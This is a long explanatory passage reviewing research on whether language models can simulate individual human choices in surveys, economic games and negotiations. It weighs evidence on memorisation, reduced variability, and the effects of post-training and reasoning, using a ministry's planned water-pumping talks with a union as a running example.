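Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to simulate individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey questions, test and games. For each participant, a model read the interview transcript and predicted the answers.

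The first version of the study became known for finding that simulated people reproduced participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. Policy researchers still cite the finding. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how adults with different skills would judge Canada's AI strategy, cites it alongside similar work on universal basic income and vaccine hesitancy.

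Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 and added simpler comparisons. The game errors in the table are average distances from the person's actual choice, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Personality (correlation) | Error in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
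| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Same guess for everyone | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The interview clearly helps predict survey answers. The best simulation gets 72.8 percent right, which is 92 percent of the participants' own consistency. But giving everyone the sample's most common answer gets 59.3 percent right, or 75 percent of that consistency, so a figure like 85 percent should be compared with a baseline of about 75 percent, not zero.

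*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2025) found that simulations of individuals differ too little from one another, and the interviews also reduced this problem. Given only demographics, Park's simulations agreed with a generic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the actual person 61 percent of the time. Given interviews and surveys, they agreed with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and with the actual person 73 percent of the time.

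### What the view predicts for games and negotiations

If capable models have learned how people tend to choose, a model playing a student in the beauty contest should often guess close to 33 or 22, and one playing a game theorist should guess lower. Simulated responders in the ultimatum game should refuse small offers about as often as people do. Models should also behave like people in unfamiliar games, and newer models should come closer than older ones. The ministry would mainly need a good description of the union, its leaders and its past disputes, and the simulated talks would then break down about as often as real ones.

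The evidence for these predictions is much weaker than the evidence for predicting survey answers. In Park's five games, which included a prisoner's dilemma and a game of trust, no simulation was appreciably better than guessing the sample's average for everyone. Simulations based on demographics alone tracked individual differences with a correlation of 0.56, and adding interviews and survey answers lowered it to about 0.5. The correlation for the participants' own repeated choices was 0.90. The simulated players also stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview reveals the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Similarly, a detailed file on the union's leaders might help a model predict what they will say about the cap but not what they will accept.

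Horton and colleagues found a similar weakness in games where one player chooses between two ways of dividing money. When given no personality description, Llama 3 tended to choose selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total. None matched the mixture of choices that people made. Horton and colleagues concede that agents without a described personality would predict people poorly in new games like these, though they had more success with agents given instructions based on economic theory.

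### The memorisation objection

Textbooks and articles describe the ultimatum game, the snow shovel survey and Milgram's experiment together with their results. A model trained on them could reproduce those results without being able to simulate anything new. Such a model would not help the ministry, which needs to simulate talks that have not happened yet.

Supporters answer with experiments whose results cannot have been in the model's training data. In the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, the correlation for unpublished studies was 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.85 for the whole archive. If GPT-4's predictions had depended on memorised results, they should have been less accurate for these studies. The 2026 version again found high correlations for studies that had not been published or posted by the model's training cutoff. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer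 personality questions* (2026) describes a smaller test of the same kind, in which GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of answers before anyone had responded.

Horton and colleagues tested whether their snow shovel result held when they changed the question. They translated it into ten languages, replaced the shovels with other goods, such as bread before a holiday, and asked GPT-4 to invent versions that would reverse the answers. Right-leaning agents still generally found price increases fairer than left-leaning ones did. This shows that GPT-4 was not reciting one famous example. Its new answers can't be checked against human ones, though, because no people answered the new questions.

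They also argue that memory can be useful, comparing a weak student who memorises the solution to one game with a good student who memorises what an equilibrium is and can find it in a new game. This comparison supports their case less than they suggest, because a model that behaves like the good student will find the equilibrium in new games, and people often do not play it.

The unpublished studies convincingly answer the objection for survey experiments, but they provide less evidence about negotiations. The survey experiments measured how people's answers change after they read something, and their questions usually have no winning answer for a model to work out. A new game often does have one, and a model can find it even if the human results were kept out of its training data.

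### Right on average, with too little spread

Jacy Anthis, who promotes simulating people with language models, acknowledges in Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* that models often give less varied answers than people and generalise poorly to new settings. In the snow shovel experiment, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times for about half of the combinations of price and political leaning, even at a sampling temperature of 1.

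Aiming to predict individuals accurately can produce answers that vary too little. In the 11–20 game, for example, always guessing 17 gave the most correct guesses. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' game choices, its error fell to 0.24, lower than that of any simulation in the table, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

In the survey, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70 percent of the human figure with demographics alone and 87 percent with interviews and survey answers. Newer models have not clearly improved on this. GPT-4o, which is much older than Claude Opus 5.5, showed little loss of spread when given only demographics.

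A loss of this size could matter a great deal to the ministry, because talks tend to fail at the extremes. If the smallest share of its current pumping that the union would accept followed a bell curve with an average of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, an offer of 65 percent would fail in about 13 of 200 talks. If the simulated unions had the right average but only 87 percent of the spread, the offer would fail in about 8 talks, and with 70 percent of the spread, in about 3.

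## The view that language models lack the limits that shape human play

Teo argued in May 2026 that simulated players vary too little because of a fundamental difference between language models and people, not a fault that better models might fix. On this view, people play as they do because they cannot complete the calculation that a game calls for, whereas a language model can skip it because its training text contains the answer.

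### A solution plus a deviation

Teo writes a person's decision in a game as

y_human = y_strategic + δ,

where y_strategic is the choice of a player with unlimited powers of calculation, and δ is whatever separates the person's actual choice from it. In the two-thirds game the equilibrium is 0, so someone who guesses 33 has a δ of 33. A language model's decision, on this account, is y_strategic alone.

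The reasoning starts from Simon's observation that people can rarely do what classical theory requires. They rely instead on rules of thumb and reference points, and δ measures the result. Language models are trained on textbooks, lecture notes and exam answers that contain worked solutions to all the famous games. A model can retrieve and recombine those solutions, much as a student can write down a remembered proof. On this view, the limits that make people fall short of the calculation don't affect the model, so δ should be close to zero in famous games.

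A model can't retrieve the solution to a new game, so it has to compute one. Its computation also has limits, such as how much text it can take into account at once, so it will deviate from the solution. Teo expects these deviations to look different from people's, since poor memory, emotion and time pressure do not cause them. The same applies in reasoning mode, where the number of steps a model reasons through depends on how much computing it is allowed, while people usually stop after one or two steps even when they have plenty of time and something to write on.

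One could object that a prompt can make a model act fair-minded or afraid of losses. Teo replies that the model is then retrieving examples of people who behave that way. The source of the behaviour would not matter to the ministry as long as the behaviour was right, but it would matter if the ministry's talks raised a situation with no examples in the training text.

To tell human deviations from a model's, Teo proposes four tests.

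| Test | What people should show | What a model should show | What a human-like result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | Deviations vary with the stakes, the wording and especially whether the opponent is a particular, named person | Deviations depend on how closely the game resembles games in the training text | The player responds to the social situation |
| Distributional asymmetry | Deviations lean to one side of the solution, as a bias such as loss aversion predicts | No such lean | A specific bias causes the deviations |
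| Path dependence | A player's last choice helps to predict the next, given the state of the game | The last choice does not help | The player carries habits or beliefs from round to round |
| Robustness to paraphrase | Deviations stay about the same across five or more wordings of one game | Deviations change with the wording | The player responds to the game and not to the text |

If human deviations failed all four tests, they would be noise and the theory would have nothing to explain. The claim about models would fail if a model showed human-like deviations in a famous game under a prompt that did not encourage them. It would also fail if a model did so in a new game that researchers had first confirmed was not in the major public training datasets.

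### Whether the deviation is more than a remainder

Any gap between people and the classical prediction counts as δ, so finding one proves nothing, as Teo acknowledges. The size of the gap also depends on the baseline, and Teo allows level-k or quantal response as the baseline where Nash equilibrium is implausible. Nagel's participants guessed 36.7 on average, so their δ is 36.7 when measured from the equilibrium of 0 but only 3.4 when measured from the one-step guess of 33.3. With the second baseline, y_strategic already includes most of what people fail to calculate, and a model that produced only y_strategic would match the average person quite well. The claim that models lack δ therefore has little content unless the baseline is fixed in advance.

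Human deviations also do not always add to a solution in this way, as Teo concedes for two of the best-known theories. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, people distort probabilities and outcomes before they weigh them. In quantal response equilibrium, one player's errors change what the others should do, so the size of a player's deviation depends on how the others play. In the earlier market-entry example with λ = 1, a noisy firm whose rival plays the Nash equilibrium enters 50 percent of the time, 17 percentage points below the equilibrium. If the rival is noisy too, the firm enters 57 percent of the time, 10 points below.

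More seriously, limited computation does not cause all of δ. Teo illustrates the additive form with a responder who refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game, but this reflects a preference about fairness, not difficulty with calculation. A model could have people's preferences without their limits, or the reverse, and the two cases could not be told apart from δ.

Models also make some human mistakes. When bidders in an auction each estimate the value of the same object, the winner tends to be the one who overestimated it most, and so pays too much. Economists call this the winner's curse, and textbooks explain how to avoid it. Yet GPT-4 made this mistake in an experiment by Shah and colleagues, which Teo includes in a survey of earlier work. The training text contains people's mistakes as well as the solutions, and a model may retrieve either.

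In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve open models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, play an ultimatum game over 100 points. A responder who refused an offer received 40 points, so the best response was to refuse anything lower. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, a boundary close to the one people use in the ordinary game. Only the one model trained to reason refused offers up to 37 and accepted those from 40 upwards.

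### An unfamiliar game in 2024

The 11–20 game suits this debate because it was less familiar to models than the beauty contest. Between February and April 2024, Gao and colleagues had eight models play it in 1,000 separate sessions each. To test whether models might be relying on memory in such games, they afterwards asked each model a hundred times to reproduce the instructions. The models succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of attempts for the beauty contest and almost never for the 11–20 game.

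The models mostly asked for 19 or 20, whereas students had favoured 17 and 18. The exception was GPT-3.5, whose answers varied more than people's. A player who asks only for 19 or 20 has a total variation distance of at least 0.82 from the students, yet earns between 20.0 and 20.2 shekels against them, nearly the 20.3 that the students earn against one another. The models also did not adjust their answers when the game changed. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. People then choose 19 more often, but the answers of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus stayed the same.

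Changing the prompt without changing the rules did affect the models' answers. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English, and telling GPT-3.5 that it was a human player, or a rational one, shifted its answers to depths of reasoning that people rarely show. Describing the backgrounds of 143 Americans who had played the game did not make the models' answers more varied. Even Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, gave varied answers that did not match the human pattern. Only a version of GPT-4o that Gao and colleagues trained on the students' choices and reasons gave answers statistically indistinguishable from the students', but reproducing its training data is little evidence of how it would play anything else.

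These results fit the prediction that models deviate in their own way when they have no solution to retrieve, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that some models misread the rules. When asked for their reasons, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet wrongly stated that asking for one shekel more than the other player earned the bonus. The study is best read as evidence about the leading models of early 2024, which could still misread a one-sentence rule.

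### Players who hold their level

In June 2026 Teo tested a revised version of the theory, according to which a model retrieves a depth of reasoning that it associates with a type of game and keeps to it throughout. The test used the Qwen 2.5 family of open models in the 360 combinations of settings described earlier.

In the beauty contest, each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers. Larger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That number is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, not a step down from 50. It is the second upper bound in the textbook argument that leads to the equilibrium, so the model may have followed that argument for two steps and stopped.

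The public goods game, in which four players divide their tokens between themselves and a common pot, shows a larger difference. A player who cares only about money contributes nothing. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens, and in the Swiss data that Teo used for comparison, contributions then fell by 0.91 tokens each round. The table gives two measures of the distance between simulated contributions and those data, averaged over the ten rounds. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap, at any amount, between the shares of simulated and real players who gave that amount or less. The Wasserstein distance is how many tokens, on average, each simulated contribution would have to change for the two distributions to match.

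| Model size (billions of parameters) | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Wasserstein distance (tokens) | Change in contribution per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 4.8 | +0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 5.8 | +0.13 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 5.1 | +0.19 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 6.5 | +0.13 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 4.9 | +0.16 |
| 32 | 0.40 | 4.5 | +0.15 |

No model size comes close to zero distance, and contributions drift up at every size. Contributions fell in only a few of the 360 combinations, by at most 0.63 tokens a round, and all of these involved one small model under competitive wording.

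The largest model did have a human-like rule for responding to others. When Teo told it what the other players would give and asked for a single decision, it raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, compared with the usual human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Such a rule can be enough to produce the decline. Bin Tareaf wrote a simple program that contributed in response to others, and its contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent of its tokens over ten rounds. The Qwen model answered an isolated question correctly but did not follow that answer when it played the game.

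The model also responded to the stated length of the game, but usually not to the final round. It gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds, which makes strategic sense because future rounds give players a reason to cooperate. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model contributed its usual amount at every temperature except one. A calculating player would have given nothing in that round, while people gave less than usual but still gave something.

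These results are a problem for the argument of May 2026. Both games are famous, so by that argument δ should have been close to zero, yet the largest model's guess of 44.44 was further from the equilibrium than the average person's. With neutral wording, the post-trained models still gave between 8 and 16 of their 20 tokens in the last round. More capable models also miss the textbook answer. In a study that Teo cites, leading models guessed around 18 in beauty contests, compared with 37 for people. The experiments support the theory's second claim, that models' deviations have a different structure, much better than its first, that models hardly deviate.

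The difference matters when a simulation includes a new institution. When people can pay to fine one another, they contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round. In Teo's simulations, the option lowered contributions by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens, and the models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters tended to fine those who had given most. Bin Tareaf also found lower final contributions with fines in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. If the ministry used such models to test a cap with fines for overpumping, it might conclude that fines backfire.

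### The amount and the source of variation

On Teo's measure of relative spread, people score 0.200 and language-model players from a single combination of settings score 0.109. Pooling players from different combinations raises the score to 0.179, about nine-tenths of the human figure, but the variation still has a different source from that in people.

The repeated games in Park's study showed that people differ from one another in lasting ways, whereas two copies of one model with the same prompt differ only through random sampling. Simulated players whose settings are drawn from a pool also differ in lasting ways, but some of those settings, such as the sampling temperature, have no counterpart in people.

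Suppose that half of a group always reason one step in the two-thirds game and guess 33, while the other half reason two steps and guess 22. The average guess is 27.5 and the standard deviation is 5.5. Simulated players who draw their guesses from a bell curve with that average and standard deviation match the amount of variation exactly. If a briefing then taught the one-step players to take a second step and left the others unchanged, everyone in the real group would guess 22. The simulation cannot predict this, because it contains no one-step players whom a briefing could change. A ministry that wanted to know how an information campaign would affect the farmers would need a simulation that captures why the farmers disagree as well as how much.

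### Adapting to partners and to stakes

Two studies from October 2026 tested whether models change their play when people would. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) used a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate. Over 100 rounds, people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing partners. Among five small open models, the largest drop was from 93 to 88 percent, and two models cooperated more with changing partners. This evidence is weak because each figure appears to come from a single run, and the model's opponent in the changing-partner condition was an agent without memory.

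The other study, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), is much stronger. It covers 3,950 games with five commercially deployed models. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. A group that pays nothing keeps an average of 40(1 − p) per player, and a group that pays exactly enough keeps an average of 20, so paying benefits the group only if p is above one-half.

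In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 percent and in none when it was 10 percent. Four of the five models paid about 20 units per player at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and every unit paid was lost. Strong dislike of risk could explain the payments above zero risk, but not these. Adding a statement that only the player's own cash mattered nearly ended the zero-risk payments for two of the four. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at 10 percent risk and its full share at 90 percent. Three models mostly gave the right answer when asked separately which strategy earned more, but kept paying the same amount.

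The models did respond to one another. In games with scripted partners, the partners' behaviour accounted for 69 to 92 percent of the variation in four models' payments, while the level of risk and its interaction with the partners' behaviour accounted for at most 5 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost completely stopped paying once the outcome was settled. Qwen3-235B usually paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, whether or not the group still needed the money, and its groups reached the target in 2 percent of games. Calling these models "static" is therefore too strong, although they responded poorly to the stakes. Huynh and colleagues ran only ten games per condition. Most of their prompts also hinted at an equal split, but removing the hint did not reduce any model's payments.

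Older models had already shown some dependence on the past. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared six models with published data on people playing rock-paper-scissors. The next choice depended on the previous result in 63 of 126 model runs and for 36 of 90 people. Teo's test of path dependence is stricter because it controls for the state of the game, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models never react to what has happened. The models had more uniform habits than people and adjusted less. Against a program that tended to repeat its choice after losing, on average people won 6.4 more rounds than they lost, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won.

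Zheng and colleagues also described the same one-round prisoner's dilemma in two ways, as a game that lasts one round and as a game that continues with probability zero. People cooperated about 10 percent of the time in both. The models' rate rose from 16 percent with the first description to 33 percent with the second, and Claude 3.5's rose from 38 to 100 percent, as the paraphrase test predicts. But the two reasoning models, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, changed by no more than about 3 points. Rewording also had little effect on four of the five models in the collective-risk game. Bin Tareaf found significant shifts in only 8 of 71 comparisons where the presentation changed and the information did not. In one of those 8, reversing the order of the two options cut a model's cooperation by 58 points. Because sensitivity to wording varies between models, it is a risk to check for in each one but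 a poor general test of whether a player is human-like.

### Newer and larger models

Larger models can come much closer than smaller ones to how people make a single choice. In Bin Tareaf's version of the 11–20 game, the Wasserstein distance between the model's choices and those of Arad and Rubinstein's students fell from 5.7 shekels for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.6 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model's match is much better than those of 2024 models, which shows that neither the game nor the training method rules out a good match.

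The same model did badly in games with several rounds. In the public goods game, it contributed 15 percent of its tokens in the first round, where people contribute about half, and nothing in the last. It was the only one of eleven models whose contributions fell. Eight of the eleven matched people in the first round, but none did in the tenth. In a prisoner's dilemma altered so that cooperating always paid more, this model cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32 percent of final rounds, as if defecting at the end were right regardless of the payoffs.

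Leading models from early 2026 cooperate less as a game nears its end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round, more than half the time until the ninth and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always at first and still did so 57 percent of the time at the end, whereas people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time by then. Claude Opus 4.6 also cooperated after 93 percent of its partner's cooperative moves but only 5 percent of the partner's defections. The leading models played only one game in each condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

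These results rule out the strongest form of the static-player claim, which Teo had limited to the sizes tested, but they do not show models moving steadily towards human behaviour. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, cooperation in OpenAI's small models fell from 50 to 1.5 percent, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 percent between versions 2.0 and 3. People cooperate in about 37 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, so the two families passed the human figure in opposite directions. If the ministry simulated the last year of a ten-year pumping agreement, a union played by Gemini 3 Pro might abandon the cap and one played by Claude Opus 4.6 might well keep to it, so the forecast would depend on which model the staff had picked.

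## Whether post-training and reasoning make models less like people

The 25 models that Affonso tested differed much less in skill than in how often they cooperated. Their scores for coordination and for depth of strategic reasoning fell within fairly narrow ranges, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ran from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. The company that made a model explained more of this variation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Affonso suggests that the models have similar skill because all companies pretrain on similar texts, and that the differences in cooperation come from post-training. But companies also differ in how they pretrain their models, so comparing finished models cannot show which stage of training causes the differences in cooperation.

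Two other comparisons are more direct. One compares a base model with the assistant developers made from it, and the other compares a model that answers immediately with the same or a similar model that deliberates first. The ministry faces both choices when it sets up its talks.

### Predicting people's responses one at a time

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with assistants. The researchers assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. In one experiment, people pressed one key for English words, such as "seaplane", and another for non-words, such as "bunkpunk". A model reads the transcript up to a given response and assigns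 a probability to each possible continuation. The researchers then calculated the model's log loss on the participant's response.

Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, whose developers publish both versions. The base model predicted human behaviour better in almost every direct comparison. The researchers measured the size of the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. The average d was 0.11 for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images.

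These effects are below 0.2, the value of d that is conventionally considered small. If the log losses of a base model and a reasoning model followed two bell curves 0.14 standard deviations apart, a random loss from the reasoning model would be higher than one from the base model 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. All the models also left a lot unpredicted. The best, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, had a log loss of 1.557, equivalent to giving every actual response a probability of 21 percent.

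Small increases in log loss can still add up over a long negotiation. If post-training raised a model's log loss by 0.05 per choice, the model would assign a person's whole sequence of 20 choices 37 percent of the probability that the base model assigned it.

The gap is also growing. The average d for instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so newer assistants are not necessarily worse than older ones, but they fall further short of their own base models.

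Post-training could make models less like people just by making them too certain. Suppose 60 percent of people press the left key and a base model gives that key a probability of 60 percent. If post-training raised the probability to 90 percent, the log loss would rise from 0.67 to 0.98, but the model's top answer would still be the left key, which matches 60 percent of people. Binz and colleagues found that the top answers of post-trained models matched people less often, so excess certainty cannot be the whole explanation. Raising the sampling temperature therefore cannot fully undo the effect, because it doesn't change which answer is most likely.

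Two features of the test limit what it implies for the ministry. The transcript always contains what the person really did up to that point, whereas a model simulating a union leader has to build on its own earlier moves, including its mistakes. The test also scores recorded responses, apparently without letting the models write out any reasoning first. The figure of 0.14 therefore reflects the effect of reasoning training on a model and is probably weak evidence about the effect of deliberation itself.

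The ministry may not be able to correct a model's behaviour by describing the union's leader in detail. Binz and colleagues opened each transcript with a short interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. The effect on predictions was negligible, ranging from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02. The interview was no more useful in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour. The participant's earlier responses may already have revealed most of what the description could add. Still, the result agrees with Park's study, in which two-hour interviews improved predictions of survey answers but not of choices in games.

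### Where people agree and where they differ

On SimBench, by contrast, instruction tuning seems to make models more like people. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, the best model on Psych-201, scored 13.3, while its instruction-tuned version scored 27.6. Hu and colleagues found that tuned models consistently beat base models above about 10 billion parameters, though base models tended to do better at smaller sizes.

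A SimBench score measures how much closer a model's prediction is to people's answers than a uniform guess is, using total variation distance: 100 × (1 − the prediction's distance from people ÷ the uniform guess's distance from people). Suppose 70 percent of unions would accept an offer. A uniform guess of 50 percent is 0.2 away. A model that predicts 80 percent is 0.1 away and scores 50, one that predicts 90 percent scores 0, and one that predicts 100 percent scores −50. To avoid dividing by zero when people split evenly, Hu and colleagues use the uniform guess's average distance over a whole dataset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 40.8, which means its error was about two-fifths smaller than that of a uniform guess. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero.

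The conflict with Psych-201 probably comes largely from how each study questioned the models. Binz and colleagues always measured the probability a model gave to a response. Hu and colleagues did so only for base models and asked tuned models to state percentages, because tuned models did substantially worse when judged by token probabilities. Post-training may therefore leave a model's knowledge of how people's responses are split largely intact while making its own choices less representative. The ministry's simulated union has to make choices, so the Psych-201 result applies to it more directly.

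The effect of tuning also depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among the options. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered scores above an entropy of about 0.8, which is a 76 to 24 split when there are two options. This suggests that a tuned model would better predict responses to an offer that 95 percent of unions accept, while a base model would do better for one that 70 percent accept.

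Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. Tuned models are better at following instructions, which adds 6.5 points on average, but their answers are less varied, which subtracts 1.7 points. The loss of variety is unsurprising, since reinforcement learning rewards high-scoring answers rather than typical ones.

Extra deliberation made almost no difference to the scores, as the table shows.

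| Model | Less deliberation | More deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (low and high effort) | 27.8 | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without and with reasoning) | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (direct and step by step) | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (direct and step by step) | 32.9 | 33.2 |

Model size mattered much more, and each doubling of parameters added roughly the same number of points. But the scores are averages over very different tasks, so an unchanged average could hide gains on some and losses on others. Even the best models predicted stated opinions better than choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas.

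### A task that people do nearly as well as possible

The results may conflict because deliberation makes a simulation more faithful where people are near the optimum and less faithful where they are not. This would follow if deliberation mainly helps a model find the strategic solution. The idea extends Teo's advice to check first how far people depart from that solution.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) studied a task of the favourable kind. One of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time, and the others do so half the time. A player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three of them unavailable in any round, and then names the one that favours red. If the first press of a button shows red, the probability that it is the right button rises from 25 to 37.5 percent. A second red from the same button raises that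 probability to 52 percent. The best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to favour red, and to name the most likely button at the end. It succeeds 67.8 percent of the time. Forty-six people completed 100 games each and succeeded about 61 percent of the time, as did the best language models.

Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a statistical model of how each player weighed the evidence. Without extended reasoning, many language models gave too much weight to early results or soon stopped counting them, and their final choices depended little on the results overall. With extended reasoning, they weighed early and late results more evenly and relied on them more, as people did. So far, this fits the proposed reconciliation well.

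However, people and models reached similar success rates in different ways. People lost only 1.5 percentage points by pressing the wrong buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they saw. Models with extended reasoning lost 5.1 points from wrong presses and 2.9 from wrong conclusions. Reasoning had cut their loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points on average, which implies that without it they lost about 14 points, much more than people did. A simulated water utility with the same profile would draw good conclusions from what the union had revealed but be poor at finding out what the union might accept.

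### Choosing between gambles

People are further from the optimum when they choose between gambles. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 such problems. They compared both the choices and the predictions with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value (the average prize over many plays). People's choices correlated with this rule at 0.48. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions correlated with it at 0.41 when the model answered directly and 0.93 when it reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o's reached 0.94. The results were similar when models made the choices themselves as simulated participants.

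The reconciliation implies that reasoning should have made these predictions worse. The table shows that the answer depends on the measure.

| Model | Correlation with people, direct | Correlation, step by step | Squared error, direct | Squared error, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
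| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The correlations with people's choices rose for every model. People prefer the better gamble more often than not, and the direct answers were poor at identifying it; GPT-4 Turbo's sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. But the squared error also rose for three of the four models. GPT-4o was the exception, but its result is probably misleading, because Liu and colleagues collected only one direct answer per problem from it, and a single answer can only predict that everyone or no one will choose a gamble.

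After reasoning step by step, the models gave the same answer every time. Reasoning made them better at predicting which option most people prefer but worse at predicting how many prefer it. For example, if 60 percent of people choose a gamble, a prediction of 100 percent identifies the more popular option but has a squared error of 0.16, while a prediction of 50 percent doesn't identify it but has a squared error of only 0.01. Reasoning therefore makes the models less useful to the ministry, which wants to know how often the talks will fail.

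Staff might not notice the problem. Liu and colleagues also point to evidence that people expect others to be more rational than they really are, so a simulated farmer who always takes the better gamble may seem realistic.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several model families on experiments first designed to reveal human biases. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers in tasks about preferences became more human-like. In tasks about beliefs, however, the large, advanced models often gave rational answers. A task about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, usually has a correct answer that a model can work out but people often get wrong. This fits the reconciliation, although more advanced models differ from older ones in size and training as well as in reasoning.

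### Bargaining and guessing games

The best-known claim that reasoning makes models less like people in bargaining rests on weaker evidence. In *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making*, Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the ultimatum game with 100 coins and compared the results with the choices of 1,000 people, whose most common offer was 50. GPT-4 offered 50 almost every time. When the prompt included ten examples of human decisions, it sometimes offered 40 instead. When each example also came with a reason and the model had to give its own, 40 became the most common offer at most of the temperatures tested. Kitadai and colleagues concluded that better reasoning moves play towards the theoretical solution and away from human behaviour.

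An offer of 40 is still far from the theoretical solution, and when the prompt included the examples, the simulated responders also refused offers of 10 or less. Kitadai and colleagues wrote the reasons in the examples, so the content of those reasons, rather than deliberation itself, may have lowered the offers.

The 2025 paper *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* interprets a very similar number in the opposite way. Its agents, whose profiles were drawn from the World Values Survey, offered 41 out of 100 on average and often refused low offers, which the paper counts as human-like bounded rationality. People also offer about 40 percent on average, according to a review of 37 studies that Affonso cites, so an offer of 40 can match the human average without matching the offer people make most often.

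The beauty contest provides better evidence that capable models play more strategically than people. In *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), five models played against opponents described as undergraduates, like those in Nagel's experiment. The models' average guesses ranged from 2.8 to 22.2, compared with 36.7 for the students. In the Llama family, a model with 70 billion parameters guessed 34.1 on average and one with 405 billion guessed 17.7, so the larger model was much further from people.

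Lower guesses were not always better, since the winning number against Nagel's students was about 24.5. The models' guesses also varied with the wording. When Alekseenko and colleagues presented the contest as a television game show in which players put stones into a pot, average guesses ranged from 0 for Llama 4 Maverick to 29 for GPT-4o mini.

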